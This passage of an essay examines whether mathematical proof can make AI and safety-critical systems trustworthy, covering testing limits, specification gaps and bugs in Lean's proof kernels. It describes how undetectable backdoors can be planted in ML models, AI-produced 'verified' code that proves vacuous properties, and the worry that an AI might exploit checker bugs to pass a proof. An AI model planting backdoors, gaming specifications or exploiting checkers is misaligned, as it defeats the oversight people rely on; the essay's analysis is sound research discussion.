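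The simpler of their two constructions uses digital signatures. In a model that approves or rejects loan applications, for example, the developer adds a routine that checks whether certain details of the application, such as the last digits of various numbers, form a valid signature. The routine reverses the model's decision if they do and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The developer holds the secret key and so can adjust any application to carry a signature. A tester without the key could submit applications for years without finding one on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature.

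This construction assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, which they do if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It only defeats people who test the model from outside. Somebody who reads the code can see the signature check, and anyone trying to prove that the model has no such check would fail when they reached it. The construction is therefore good evidence that proof can rule out things that testing can't.

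The other construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the whole model and its training data. The developer runs the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the "random" numbers it uses. The resulting model looks like an honestly trained one, but a small secret change to any input can flip its answer. The theorem covers certain simple kinds of network, not today's chatbots, and it assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard. For one kind of network, the problem is continuous learning with errors, which amounts to finding a hidden direction in noisy data. For the other, it is a version of sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables. An efficient method for solving the relevant problem would remove the guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden.

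This stronger result limits proof as well as testing. Suppose an efficient program could take any honestly trained model of this kind and prove that it had no such backdoor. The program would never succeed on a backdoored model, because the statement would be false. It could therefore distinguish honestly trained models from backdoored ones, which no efficient program can do, by the theorem. So a buyer who receives only the finished model can't expect proof to work where testing fails. They would also need something from the developer, such as evidence that the random numbers came from a public source.

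People may be able to remove a backdoor without ever detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed how in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x. Instead of asking the model about x, which may contain a trigger, the user picks a random r and uses the identity

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model receives only x + r and r, which each look random, so the attacker's trigger never reaches it. The full method uses the same idea but also allows for a model that is sometimes wrong. It works if the correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other functions with a simple structure, but nobody has such a function for what a chatbot should say.

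### How far other knowledge can help

The 340,000-year figure applies when the engineer knows only that the system hasn't failed. Engineers usually know more. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, prior knowledge counts as b extra hours of failure-free operation. After n hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will run for another b + n hours before it fails. For an even chance of a million more hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, an engineer must have started with knowledge equivalent to 999,000 hours of failure-free operation.

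A good track record doesn't provide that much confidence. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten met the standard. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next project will meet the standard is 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

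Knowing how the system works can help far more than testing it. Anyone who has read min(requested, 10) hardly needs to test it. But reading it gives them the two-case proof, or something close to it, so someone who thinks trust requires proof can fairly cite this example as support.

A more promising version of the reply comes from Littlewood and Strigini (2011), who point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good engineering practice is evidence that a program has *no* faults, rather than evidence that it fails at some low rate. If an engineer has good grounds for being 99% sure that a flight program is perfect, there is at most a 1% chance that a fault in it will cause a failure, however long the fleet flies. That is better than the 10% chance that the aviation standard allows over the fleet's lifetime. A proof could help justify the 99%, as might careful design and inspection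 for a very simple program, but it's hard to see what would justify it for a neural network that nobody understands.

Testers can also create dangerous situations deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose a situation comes up once in a million hours, and testers create it 3,000 times. If the system handles it correctly every time, its chance of failing in that situation is below about one in 1,000, so the risk from that situation is below one failure per billion hours. This takes days instead of millennia. But the testers have to reproduce the situation realistically, know how often it occurs, and think of it in the first place, which they would never have done with 31,337.

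Some systems can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that for a system that receives one input a day, tests that take a tenth of a second each would cut the expected wait for a one-in-a-billion failure from over a million years to 1.3 years. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that engineers could simulate far more operation than in 1993, but that the results then depend on whether the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are correct can be trusted. For a pump, checking an answer means comparing it with the number 10, but for an AI system that gives medical advice, it may take a doctor.

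Many uses don't need such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite a guideline for British nuclear plants that told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 failure-free trials are enough to support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the plant needs. Littlewood and Strigini also mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a useful number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

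These replies work for many systems, but not for the ones that worry Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell. Confirming by observation that a system meets Russell's limit of a one-in-100-million risk of extinction per year would take 300 million years without an extinction, and nobody could repeat the test after a failure.

### Does the failure of testing leave only proof?

The statistical argument shows that testing alone can't justify trust at extreme levels of reliability. It doesn't show that proof is necessary, since that would also require every other kind of evidence to fall short, or that proof can justify trust at those levels.

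Butler and Finelli wrote that experiments can't settle whether formal verification produces more reliable software than redundancy does at these extreme levels of reliability, because the experiments would take just as long as the tests. People have to choose between the two methods using extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning". A proof is reasoning of that kind, so it doesn't take years of waiting.

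But the pump's proof assumes that the motor works. Someone who claims that the *whole pump* overdoses a patient less than once per billion hours has to show that the motor is at least that reliable. If their only evidence is that the motors haven't failed yet, they need three billion hours of operation without a failure. There is also no track record of proofs to rely on. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

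## Does a proof show that a system will do what people want in the real world?

Suppose a hospital moves a pump that delivers min(requested, 10) units from an adult ward to a children's ward. A baby there needs 1 unit, and the nurse types 10 by mistake. The pump delivers 10, which could kill the baby. The proof is still correct, because it only established that the output doesn't exceed 10.

The motor and the chip worked correctly, but the specification didn't match what the hospital wanted. Even with a perfect specification, there would still be a gap between the mathematical description of the pump and the machine beside the bed. Anyone who defends the sufficiency claim has to close both gaps.

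### A correct proof of the wrong thing

The engineer could make the limit depend on weight. If 10 units is the right limit for a 70 kg adult, the program might deliver

min(requested, weight / 7)

so that a 7 kg baby gets at most 1 unit. The engineer can prove that the output never exceeds this limit. But if the nurse enters the baby's weight in pounds, which is about 15.4, the limit rises to 2.2 units and the proof still holds. A baby with failing kidneys might need a lower limit again. Each new clause covers a danger that somebody thought of, and the proof can't reveal the dangers that nobody did.

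*Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a paper on specifications written by AI, calls the difference between what a user wants and what a specification requires the "intent-specification gap". A computer can easily check that a specification is well formed, but this check doesn't establish that the specification matches what the user wanted.

Mathematicians have often faced the problem recently, because AI systems now write Lean proofs faster than people can read them. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, even though it is false because 0³ + 0³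 = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless. Nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, so sooner or later the failed attempts will make somebody suspicious. A mistake that makes a statement *easier* to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer wants to show that the pump never goes over its limit, and expresses this as "10 minus the delivered dose is never negative":

```
theorem never_over_limit (delivered : Nat) :
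    10 - delivered ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

This proof is valid, but the theorem puts no limit on the dose, despite its name. There are no negative natural numbers, so Lean defines 10 − 400 as 0, and the theorem is true of a pump that delivers 400 units.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looks for mistakes like these in five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. The authors' software raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 statements, including 796 about subtractions that might behave like the one above. In 398 cases it certified the fault, for example by finding a counterexample. These totals overstate the number of separate faults, because the audit covered several versions of the same collections, and half of the certified cases were improper axioms in a single collection.

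Still, the faults affected results. Two AI provers solved none of 20 statements with certified faults. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. But repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

AI provers are good at exposing false statements. *Maestro* (2026) describes a prover that disproved 22 benchmark statements, most of which were faulty translations of sound mathematics. One of them should have concluded that f(1/2) is irrational for a certain kind of function f. The translation instead had `f 1/2`, which in Lean means f(1) divided by 2. For these functions, f(1) is a divergent infinite sum, which Lean defines as 0, so the conclusion became that 0 is irrational. Half of the 22 came from a collection of statements that arise in verifying programs, so the problem also occurs outside pure mathematics.

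When a bad translation makes a statement too easy, though, the prover succeeds. An AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 on a well-known list of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a formal version weaker than what Erdős intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed the error until the system found a trivial proof.

A successful proof can sometimes be good evidence that the formal statement is correct. The company Axiom recently used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand the formal statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard, writing on Xena, hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. That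 makes sense for a complete list, since an error in one definition would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false.

Proving a safety property usually doesn't show that the property captures what people want. If an engineer leaves a dangerous case out of the definition of "overdose", it becomes easier to prove that a drug pump never causes one.

### "Verified" on the label

Sometimes the formal statement is fine, but people mistake it for a different one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard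 has no reason to think the results are wrong. But someone who heard only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily believe that Lean had checked its main result.

Something similar happens with software. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one standard set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement about what the output should be. The verifier had confirmed, for example, that the program would eventually stop, but not that its answers were right. Only 1.9% had a proof that referred to a separately defined specification.

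The 1.9% figure is less bad than it sounds, because Vempaty and colleagues were reproducing another team's method that did not require such statements, and because a program can contain a meaningful requirement without referring to a separate specification. I would put more weight on the same paper's result for a system that always connects the proof to a specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of that system's verified programs still failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires that the answer not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

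### When the written argument and the checked one differ

People may also want a formal proof to confirm their *reasons* for believing something. In 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a written proof and a Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, but dispute whether it checks the written argument.

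Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the written proof and the Lean version differ. In one lemma, the written proof controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions use different methods to reach different bounds on a term involving pressure. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean version can't show that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

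When an AI system translates a proof into Lean, it keeps revising its attempt until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, so the result can differ from the proof that the user supplied. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so Lean's check showed that the theorem was true but didn't reveal the error in the original proof.

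This kind of mismatch hardly matters if a hospital only wants to know whether its pump has a dose limit. It matters more if the hospital reads the written argument to decide whether the limit would still hold with a different motor, because the reasons given might be wrong even though the theorem about the old motor is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully, even with the help of a machine that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This is because a text may define a number that doesn't exist, and there is no general way to find out whether it does. The result doesn't prevent a person from checking a particular specification, especially one as short as the pump's.

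But leaving that check to AI has gone badly at least once. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checking for faithfulness. For one of the books, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. A Lean user who looked through the formalised statements reported that he couldn't find any that were accurate.

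### Writing down "harm" and "honesty"

An engineer can write a specification about the dose directly, because the dose is a number that the pump's program already computes with. It is harder to specify that the pump never harms the patient, because the engineer has to define harm. Every dose of a strong painkiller makes the patient drowsy and carries some risk, so if harm means making anything worse, the pump can never run. If harm means leaving the patient worse off overall than no treatment would, the engineer has to predict what would have happened without treatment, and a badly run pump meets the specification as long as it is slightly better than nothing.

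Before anyone could begin a proof about an AI system that gives advice, the formal specification would also have to settle questions that people disagree about: whether the system causes harm when a user acts on its advice, how far into the future to look, and how to weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to one.

Honesty is also hard to specify formally. One could require the system to assert only sentences it believes, but the proof would be about a program, so somebody would have to define "asserts" and "believes" in terms of the numbers the program computes. Requiring instead that the system never output a false sentence avoids the need to define belief, but it calls for a formal test of truth for every sentence the system might produce. True sentences can also mislead. For example, a pump that skipped ten doses and then delivered five on time could display "last five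 doses delivered on time" without saying anything false. A system that never outputs anything would also satisfy either requirement.

Small parts of honesty are easy to specify. For example, an engineer could prove that the dose on the pump's screen always equals the dose that the program sent to the motor. This proof would be valuable, but proving that a chatbot is honest would require much more.

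AI may help people write better specifications. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that language models wrote requirements for existing Java programs, and that these requirements caught one in eight real bugs from a large collection, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. So AI can point out conditions that programmers overlooked. But the requirements missed most of the bugs, and the collection contained only bugs that people had already recognised. To write a specification that rules out harm, people would first have to agree on what counts as harm.

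### From the program to the machine

Suppose the hospital somehow gets the specification exactly right. Does the proof now show what the pump will do?

The computer scientist Tony Hoare thought that deduction could go very far. University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* quotes his claim that all the consequences of running a program in any given environment can, in principle, be worked out from its text by "purely deductive reasoning". The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea in 1988, in *Program verification*. His argument goes roughly like this:

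1. A proof can give certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms.
2. A program running on a computer is part of a physical process of cause and effect.
3. People learn about physical causes from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. Therefore, no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

The two-case proof is about the mathematical function min(requested, 10). The chip in a particular pump is supposed to compute this function, but it might compute something else if its memory is damaged. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility."

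The article made many computer scientists furious. Ten of them wrote a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, complaining that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals. They said verification was never supposed to provide an absolute guarantee. Hoare's writing gives some support to both sides. He accepted that confidence in a program's results would be limited by "the reliability of the electronics". But he also wrote about establishing the correctness of the hardware with mathematical certainty, which Fetzer said was impossible.

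The logician Jon Barwise gave the best reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He blamed much of the quarrel on the "Fallacy of Identification", or confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A proof about a model shows that the machine has the proved property if the model fits the machine closely enough. There is usually no way to prove that the model fits, but the same is true when an engineer calculates whether a bridge will hold, and people still find that calculation useful.

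Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and understand how they work. So a genuine proof that a program is correct is usually a reliable sign that the program will run as intended.

Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to point out that Barwise had quoted Hoare without the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words didn't resolve the ambiguity, since "environment" could mean the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Hoare's claim is defensible if it is about the model, but Fetzer's argument applies if it is about the surroundings.

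Fetzer's and Barwise's views were closer than the anger suggested. In a later online argument, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Some of his critics remained unsatisfied. Thirty-six years after joining in one of the critical letters, Paulson still wondered what Fetzer had been thinking (*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, 2025).

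Barwise seems right that Fetzer's argument is no reason to give up on verification, but the argument is a good objection to the claim that proof makes a machine absolutely trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that only mathematical proof gives absolutely trustable information. They were right at most about the conditional claim that a machine has the proven property if it fits the model. We have to use inspection and testing to check whether a real machine fits the model, and testing has limits.

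Barwise was much less optimistic about whole computer systems than about programs. A system works correctly if it does the job people need done, so a proof would have to cover its users and surroundings as well as its program. Barwise asked who "really gives a damn" that a program correctly computes an algorithm if it is the wrong algorithm. A model of the users might need to include what they believe about the program, what they want and how well they can handle a mouse. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Many bugs in finished programs come from situations nobody anticipated, and in air traffic control there may be no second chance to improve the model.

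### Can anyone prove that DNA is safe?

The proposals for provably safe AI depend on models of this difficult kind. The clearest test case is the DNA synthesizer that Tegmark and Omohundro want to build, which would run only with a proof that its product is safe for people.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, said that asking for a proof that a new genetic sequence is harmless amounts to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The proof would need a model of how the sequence might interact with all the genetic material in the human body, and biologists don't yet know what much of that material does.

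Besides the biology, the proof would need measurements of people's bodies, or a model that covered every possible body, because the effect of a virus depends on the person who catches it. The proof would have to hold for years after infection. To cover an epidemic, it would also have to include how people travel and whether they obey health advice. A more capable AI could find proofs faster, but it would still need the measurements, and an AI that could build the whole model might already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Finally, someone would have to keep inspecting the synthesizer to make sure it still matched its description.

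Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems so that the safety proofs are manageable, instead of having to verify whatever systems already exist. He also argues that physicists already have equations accurate enough for everyday conditions, and that a proof needn't simulate every detail of what a system will do.

A weight on a spring is a good example. If the weight has mass m and the spring has stiffness k, its acceleration a at position x satisfies

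m·a = −k·x

One could simulate the motion moment by moment. But consider the total energy, where v is the speed:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy changes at the rate v(m·a + k·x), which is zero by the first equation. Since ½kx² can never be more than E, the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from the centre. These few lines of algebra prove the bound for all future time. The bound also holds for a spring with friction, because friction only reduces the energy. But if somebody pushes the weight, the energy can rise and the bound no longer applies.

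This is a good answer to the claim that proofs about physical systems need impossibly detailed simulations, but it works because a single simple quantity limits everything the engineer cares about. Nobody has found such a quantity for what a DNA sequence does to a human body. The right equations for particles don't provide one, and scientists who study cells rely on approximations and experiments at every level in between.

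Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally to the guaranteed safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, in which a proof holds relative to a world model. Somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate. As Hatfield-Dodds put it in the talk, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time asking directly which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't be a problem.

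The proof moves the problem, which can be very useful if the new problem is easier. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world. Its level of detail can depend on the specification, but it should be cautious, meaning that it allows for more possibilities than can really happen. If the model allows everything the real system can do, and everything the model allows is safe, then everything the real system can do is safe.

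For instance, suppose the engineer doesn't know exactly how the pump's motor behaves, but has good evidence that it always delivers between 95% and 105% of the commanded dose. If the program caps its commands at 9.5 units, the patient gets at most

9.5 × 1.05 = 9.975 units

which is under the limit of 10. The engineer doesn't need a theory of friction or wear. The proof has reduced a question about the whole pump to a question about one motor, which a technician can test. The answer still won't be certain, and the tests would have to include conditions that an attacker might create, such as someone squeezing the bag of fluid.

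But caution makes the program less useful. If the motor might deliver twice the commanded dose, the program has to cap its commands at 5 units, and some patients won't get enough. If the motor might deliver any amount, zero is the only command that is provably safe.

The same trade-off is much worse for DNA. A synthesizer that treated every sequence outside an approved list as dangerous would reject almost everything, because there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of just 50 letters. A laboratory couldn't use it to make a new vaccine.

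A less ambitious specification would require the machine to refuse known pathogens. For example, it might require that no 50-letter stretch of an order match a stretch of any listed pathogen in more than 40 places. A program can compare letters, so an engineer could prove that the screening software enforces this rule without proving anything about biology. The rule would stop some attacks, but someone could still make a pathogen that isn't on the list, or order 49-letter pieces and join them together.

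Dalrymple and colleagues want more than this. Their specification limits the risk that a sequence will be harmful, which again requires a model that connects molecules to disease. A partial, cautious model is a good answer to Hatfield-Dodds for the motor, but it hasn't yet made it any easier to show that new DNA is safe for people.

### Which properties survive both gaps?

A proof is most likely to show that a system will do what people want when they can state the property in terms of things the machine itself handles, and when the property depends on only a few physical assumptions. Examples are "the program never commands more than 10 units", "this chip won't run a program without a valid signature", and "the synthesizer rejects every order that matches the list". People can read and argue about specifications like these, and engineers can test the hardware they depend on.

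"The patient never receives more than 10 units" is a little harder to establish, because it needs good evidence about the motor. "The patient comes to no harm" is much harder, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of harm (the first gap) or an adequate model of the patient (the second).

It is also harder to prove that a program never damages anything else than to prove that it resists attack. Proving that it resists attack can be a huge job, because engineers need to consider every message that could reach the program, but the only system they need to describe is one they have. To prove that it never damages anything else, they would need to describe everything it might affect. For example, an ordinary-looking message from the program could trigger an unknown fault in a hospital's server on another continent, and the proof could rule this out only if it included a description of that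 server.

Tegmark and Omohundro's approach looks most promising for locks, such as chips that run only signed programs, and least promising for judging whether an outcome is safe. Locks could prevent a lot of harm, but a theorem about a lock is only part of the case that it will do so. A chip that provably runs only signed programs will still run a dangerous one if the person with the key signs it.

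## If no person reads a proof, why believe it?

A theorem about a lock is useful only if its proof is valid. Anyone can check the pump's two-case proof by reading it, but proofs about real programs can be thousands of times longer. Usually nobody has read those from start to finish, and people believe them because a computer accepted them.

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs that no person reads shouldn't convince anyone. They pointed out that even in mathematics, a proof by itself gives little confidence in a theorem. Its author shows it to colleagues, who may find a hole. Referees read it, and then a wider audience does. If it survives, other mathematicians put it in their own words, generalise it, and use it in their own work. Confidence in the theorem builds up gradually. The process is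 slow and can fail. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years, but another mathematician, Heawood, then found a fatal flaw in it without using formal logic.

Proofs about programs get none of this attention, because they are long and dull, and each is about only one program. In a 1977 version of the paper, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program for verification and later gets back a one-word verdict, "VERIFIED", with 20,000 lines of proof attached. Nobody will discuss that proof, so people can only believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or not believe it.

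De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group that announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's work, although both badly wanted to. A third group eventually sided with the Americans. De Millo and colleagues told this story to show that a proof full of calculations is weak evidence, but it also counts against relying on expert readers, who can miss an error in such a proof. If both groups had written their proofs formally, a sound checker would have rejected at least one of them.

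The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a 1979 letter to the editor, and later granted that it made some excellent observations. But he complained that it presented a choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and a wildly unrealistic kind of verification that only naive people wanted, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

De Millo and colleagues were probably right that nobody will read a proof about one pump's software for pleasure. But if a computer checks the proof, people can instead read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the checker's kernel. The kernel is worth reading because the same few thousand lines can check the proofs for every pump. Definitions can also go through something like the social process that De Millo and colleagues described in 1979. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about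 the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has more than 700 contributors and nearly 300,000 theorems. Because contributors build on one another's definitions, a bad definition is likely to cause trouble for one of them.

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three authors, renewed the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers. They object that the formal statement may be wrong, that somebody has to check the checker, and that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it's valid. The first objection is serious, as the faulty Lean statements described earlier show. The third is mostly about mathematics. Mathematicians want a proof to give them ideas, and DeMillo and Lipton complain that a checker's verdict conveys only one bit of information. But a hospital only needs to know whether the property claimed for its pump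 has been proved, so one bit is enough if it's reliable.

### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton write that a mathematician who accepts a machine-checked proof has to trust the language model that produced the argument, the software that translated it into Lean, the Lean compiler, and the engineers who wrote the kernel. But the mathematician doesn't need to trust the language model, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how it was produced. The translation software doesn't need to be trusted either, once somebody has checked that the theorem is stated correctly. The mathematician does have to trust the compiler and the kernel, and DeMillo and Lipton cite a famous lecture to show how serious this problem is.

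Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, altered a C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations into any new copy of itself that it compiled. He could then delete both from the source code. The source code of the compiler and the login program now looked innocent, but every copy the altered compiler produced from it had the flaw.

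The same trick would work on a proof checker. A corrupt compiler could recognise the kernel's source code and add an instruction to accept any proof of a theorem called `dose_capped`. Even a careful reading of the source code would not reveal the added instruction. Thompson concluded that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that the software is clean.

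The standard answer is to keep the kernel small and have different people write additional kernels in different programming languages. Lean's official kernel is written in C++, an independent one called nanoda is in Rust, and a third, lean4lean, is in Lean itself. A corrupt C++ compiler would not affect nanoda, so an attacker would also need to corrupt the Rust compiler, or something both depend on, such as the processor. A proof that exploits an ordinary mistake in one kernel should fail in another, and Lean's developers said in a June 2026 presentation that such disagreements expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone.

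This again relies on redundancy, which worked less well than Knight and Leveson had hoped, because their 27 versions of a program often failed on the same inputs. Proof checkers faced a much harder test in 2026 because AI models became good at finding bugs.

### A false disproof

In logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Lean has a statement called False that should have no proof, and anyone who gets a kernel to accept a proof of False can then prove anything, including that a pump delivering 500 units never delivers more than 10. In March 2026, seven proofs of False turned up in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, and in July a proof of False turned up in Lean.

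On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan boiled it down to a short proof of False and reported it. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean.)

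The kernel's bug concerned inductive types, which are kinds of data defined by the ways of building them. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. One type can contain another, as when a tree's branches form a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles this by creating a simpler temporary type and checking that instead. But some types have a parameter, a sort of label, that doesn't affect their contents. The temporary type left out this parameter, so the kernel never checked it and could accept an invalid one. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the error, but a program can bypass the interface and send a definition straight to the kernel.

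Nanoda did check the label, but it had a different bug. When a proof took a field out of a structure, Nanoda didn't check that the proof had named the right kind of structure. Kumar's proof exploited this second bug with an expression placed in the one spot that the official kernel didn't check.

De Moura describes two unrelated bugs, one in nanoda and one in Lean's official kernel, and nanoda checked what the official kernel had missed. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. This evidence doesn't support DeMillo and Lipton's claim that nanoda failed because of "shared architectural blind spots". Their explanation does fit lean4lean, which had the official kernel's bug because it had copied that part of the design.

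Still, the fact that the bugs were unrelated gives less protection against an attacker than against random errors. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one random false proof in a thousand, and did so independently, only about one in a million would get past both. But an attacker who knows both bugs can write a single proof that exploits both, and it will get past the two checkers every time. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Protection against an attacker depends on at least one checker having no bug the attacker can find.

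Paulson (2026), who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was harsher. Two days after the bug report, he wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. He compared using one to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

Within days there was better evidence that a second checker helps. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel and found several. Nanoda, the second checker, caught all of them, according to de Moura. This shows that the two kernels often fail in different places. It doesn't show that a second checker has ever stopped a false proof that somebody was relying on, because Selsam was looking for bugs on purpose.

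Paulson's other argument, that Lean's kernel does too much, has held up better. In Isabelle and its relatives, people construct inductive types from a few simpler axioms instead of building them into the kernel. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean's July bug was in the code for inductive types, and Paulson says a number of Rocq's bugs came from similar machinery. He admits that Isabelle isn't perfect, and recommends even smaller systems to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

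### Proving the checker

Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, thought the real fix was to prove that a checker never accepts a false proof. His first attempt, described in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), was a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler logical system. It worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow, so he abandoned it. The work also produced a tool that builds Lean's inductive types from a few basic ones, much as Paulson would like.

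The eventual result was a kernel called con-leche. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all its statements can be interpreted as true statements about sets. No such interpretation could make False true, so con-leche never accepts a proof of False. The proof rules out any slip like July's in the kernel's code, and it also covers the possibility that the rules of Lean's logic are faulty.

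However, the proof doesn't cover the compiler or the other software that con-leche needs to run. To reduce the risk from bugs in that software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler probably won't also be in Rust's, so if both versions accept a proof, a compiler bug is unlikely to be the reason.

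The arrangement is also somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If that kernel still has a bug, it might have accepted a bad proof, but only if the proof made use of the bug, either by a remarkable accident or because Claude had cheated. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to. That is mildly reassuring, but people who worry about deceptive AI will want stronger evidence. They can run the proof through the other kernels as well.

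DeMillo and Lipton warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one undetected flaw in a shared library undermines everything people later build on it. A false theorem in Mathlib would let people prove anything. But formal proofs are much easier to recheck than ordinary ones. Con-leche can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. If mathematicians find an error in an old journal article, they need more than an afternoon to recheck everything that cites it.

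### Millions of lines

The largest tests so far have come from mathematics. In August 2026, Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, an expert who had been working on his own formal proof of the theorem, to look at it, but he didn't try to read the whole proof.

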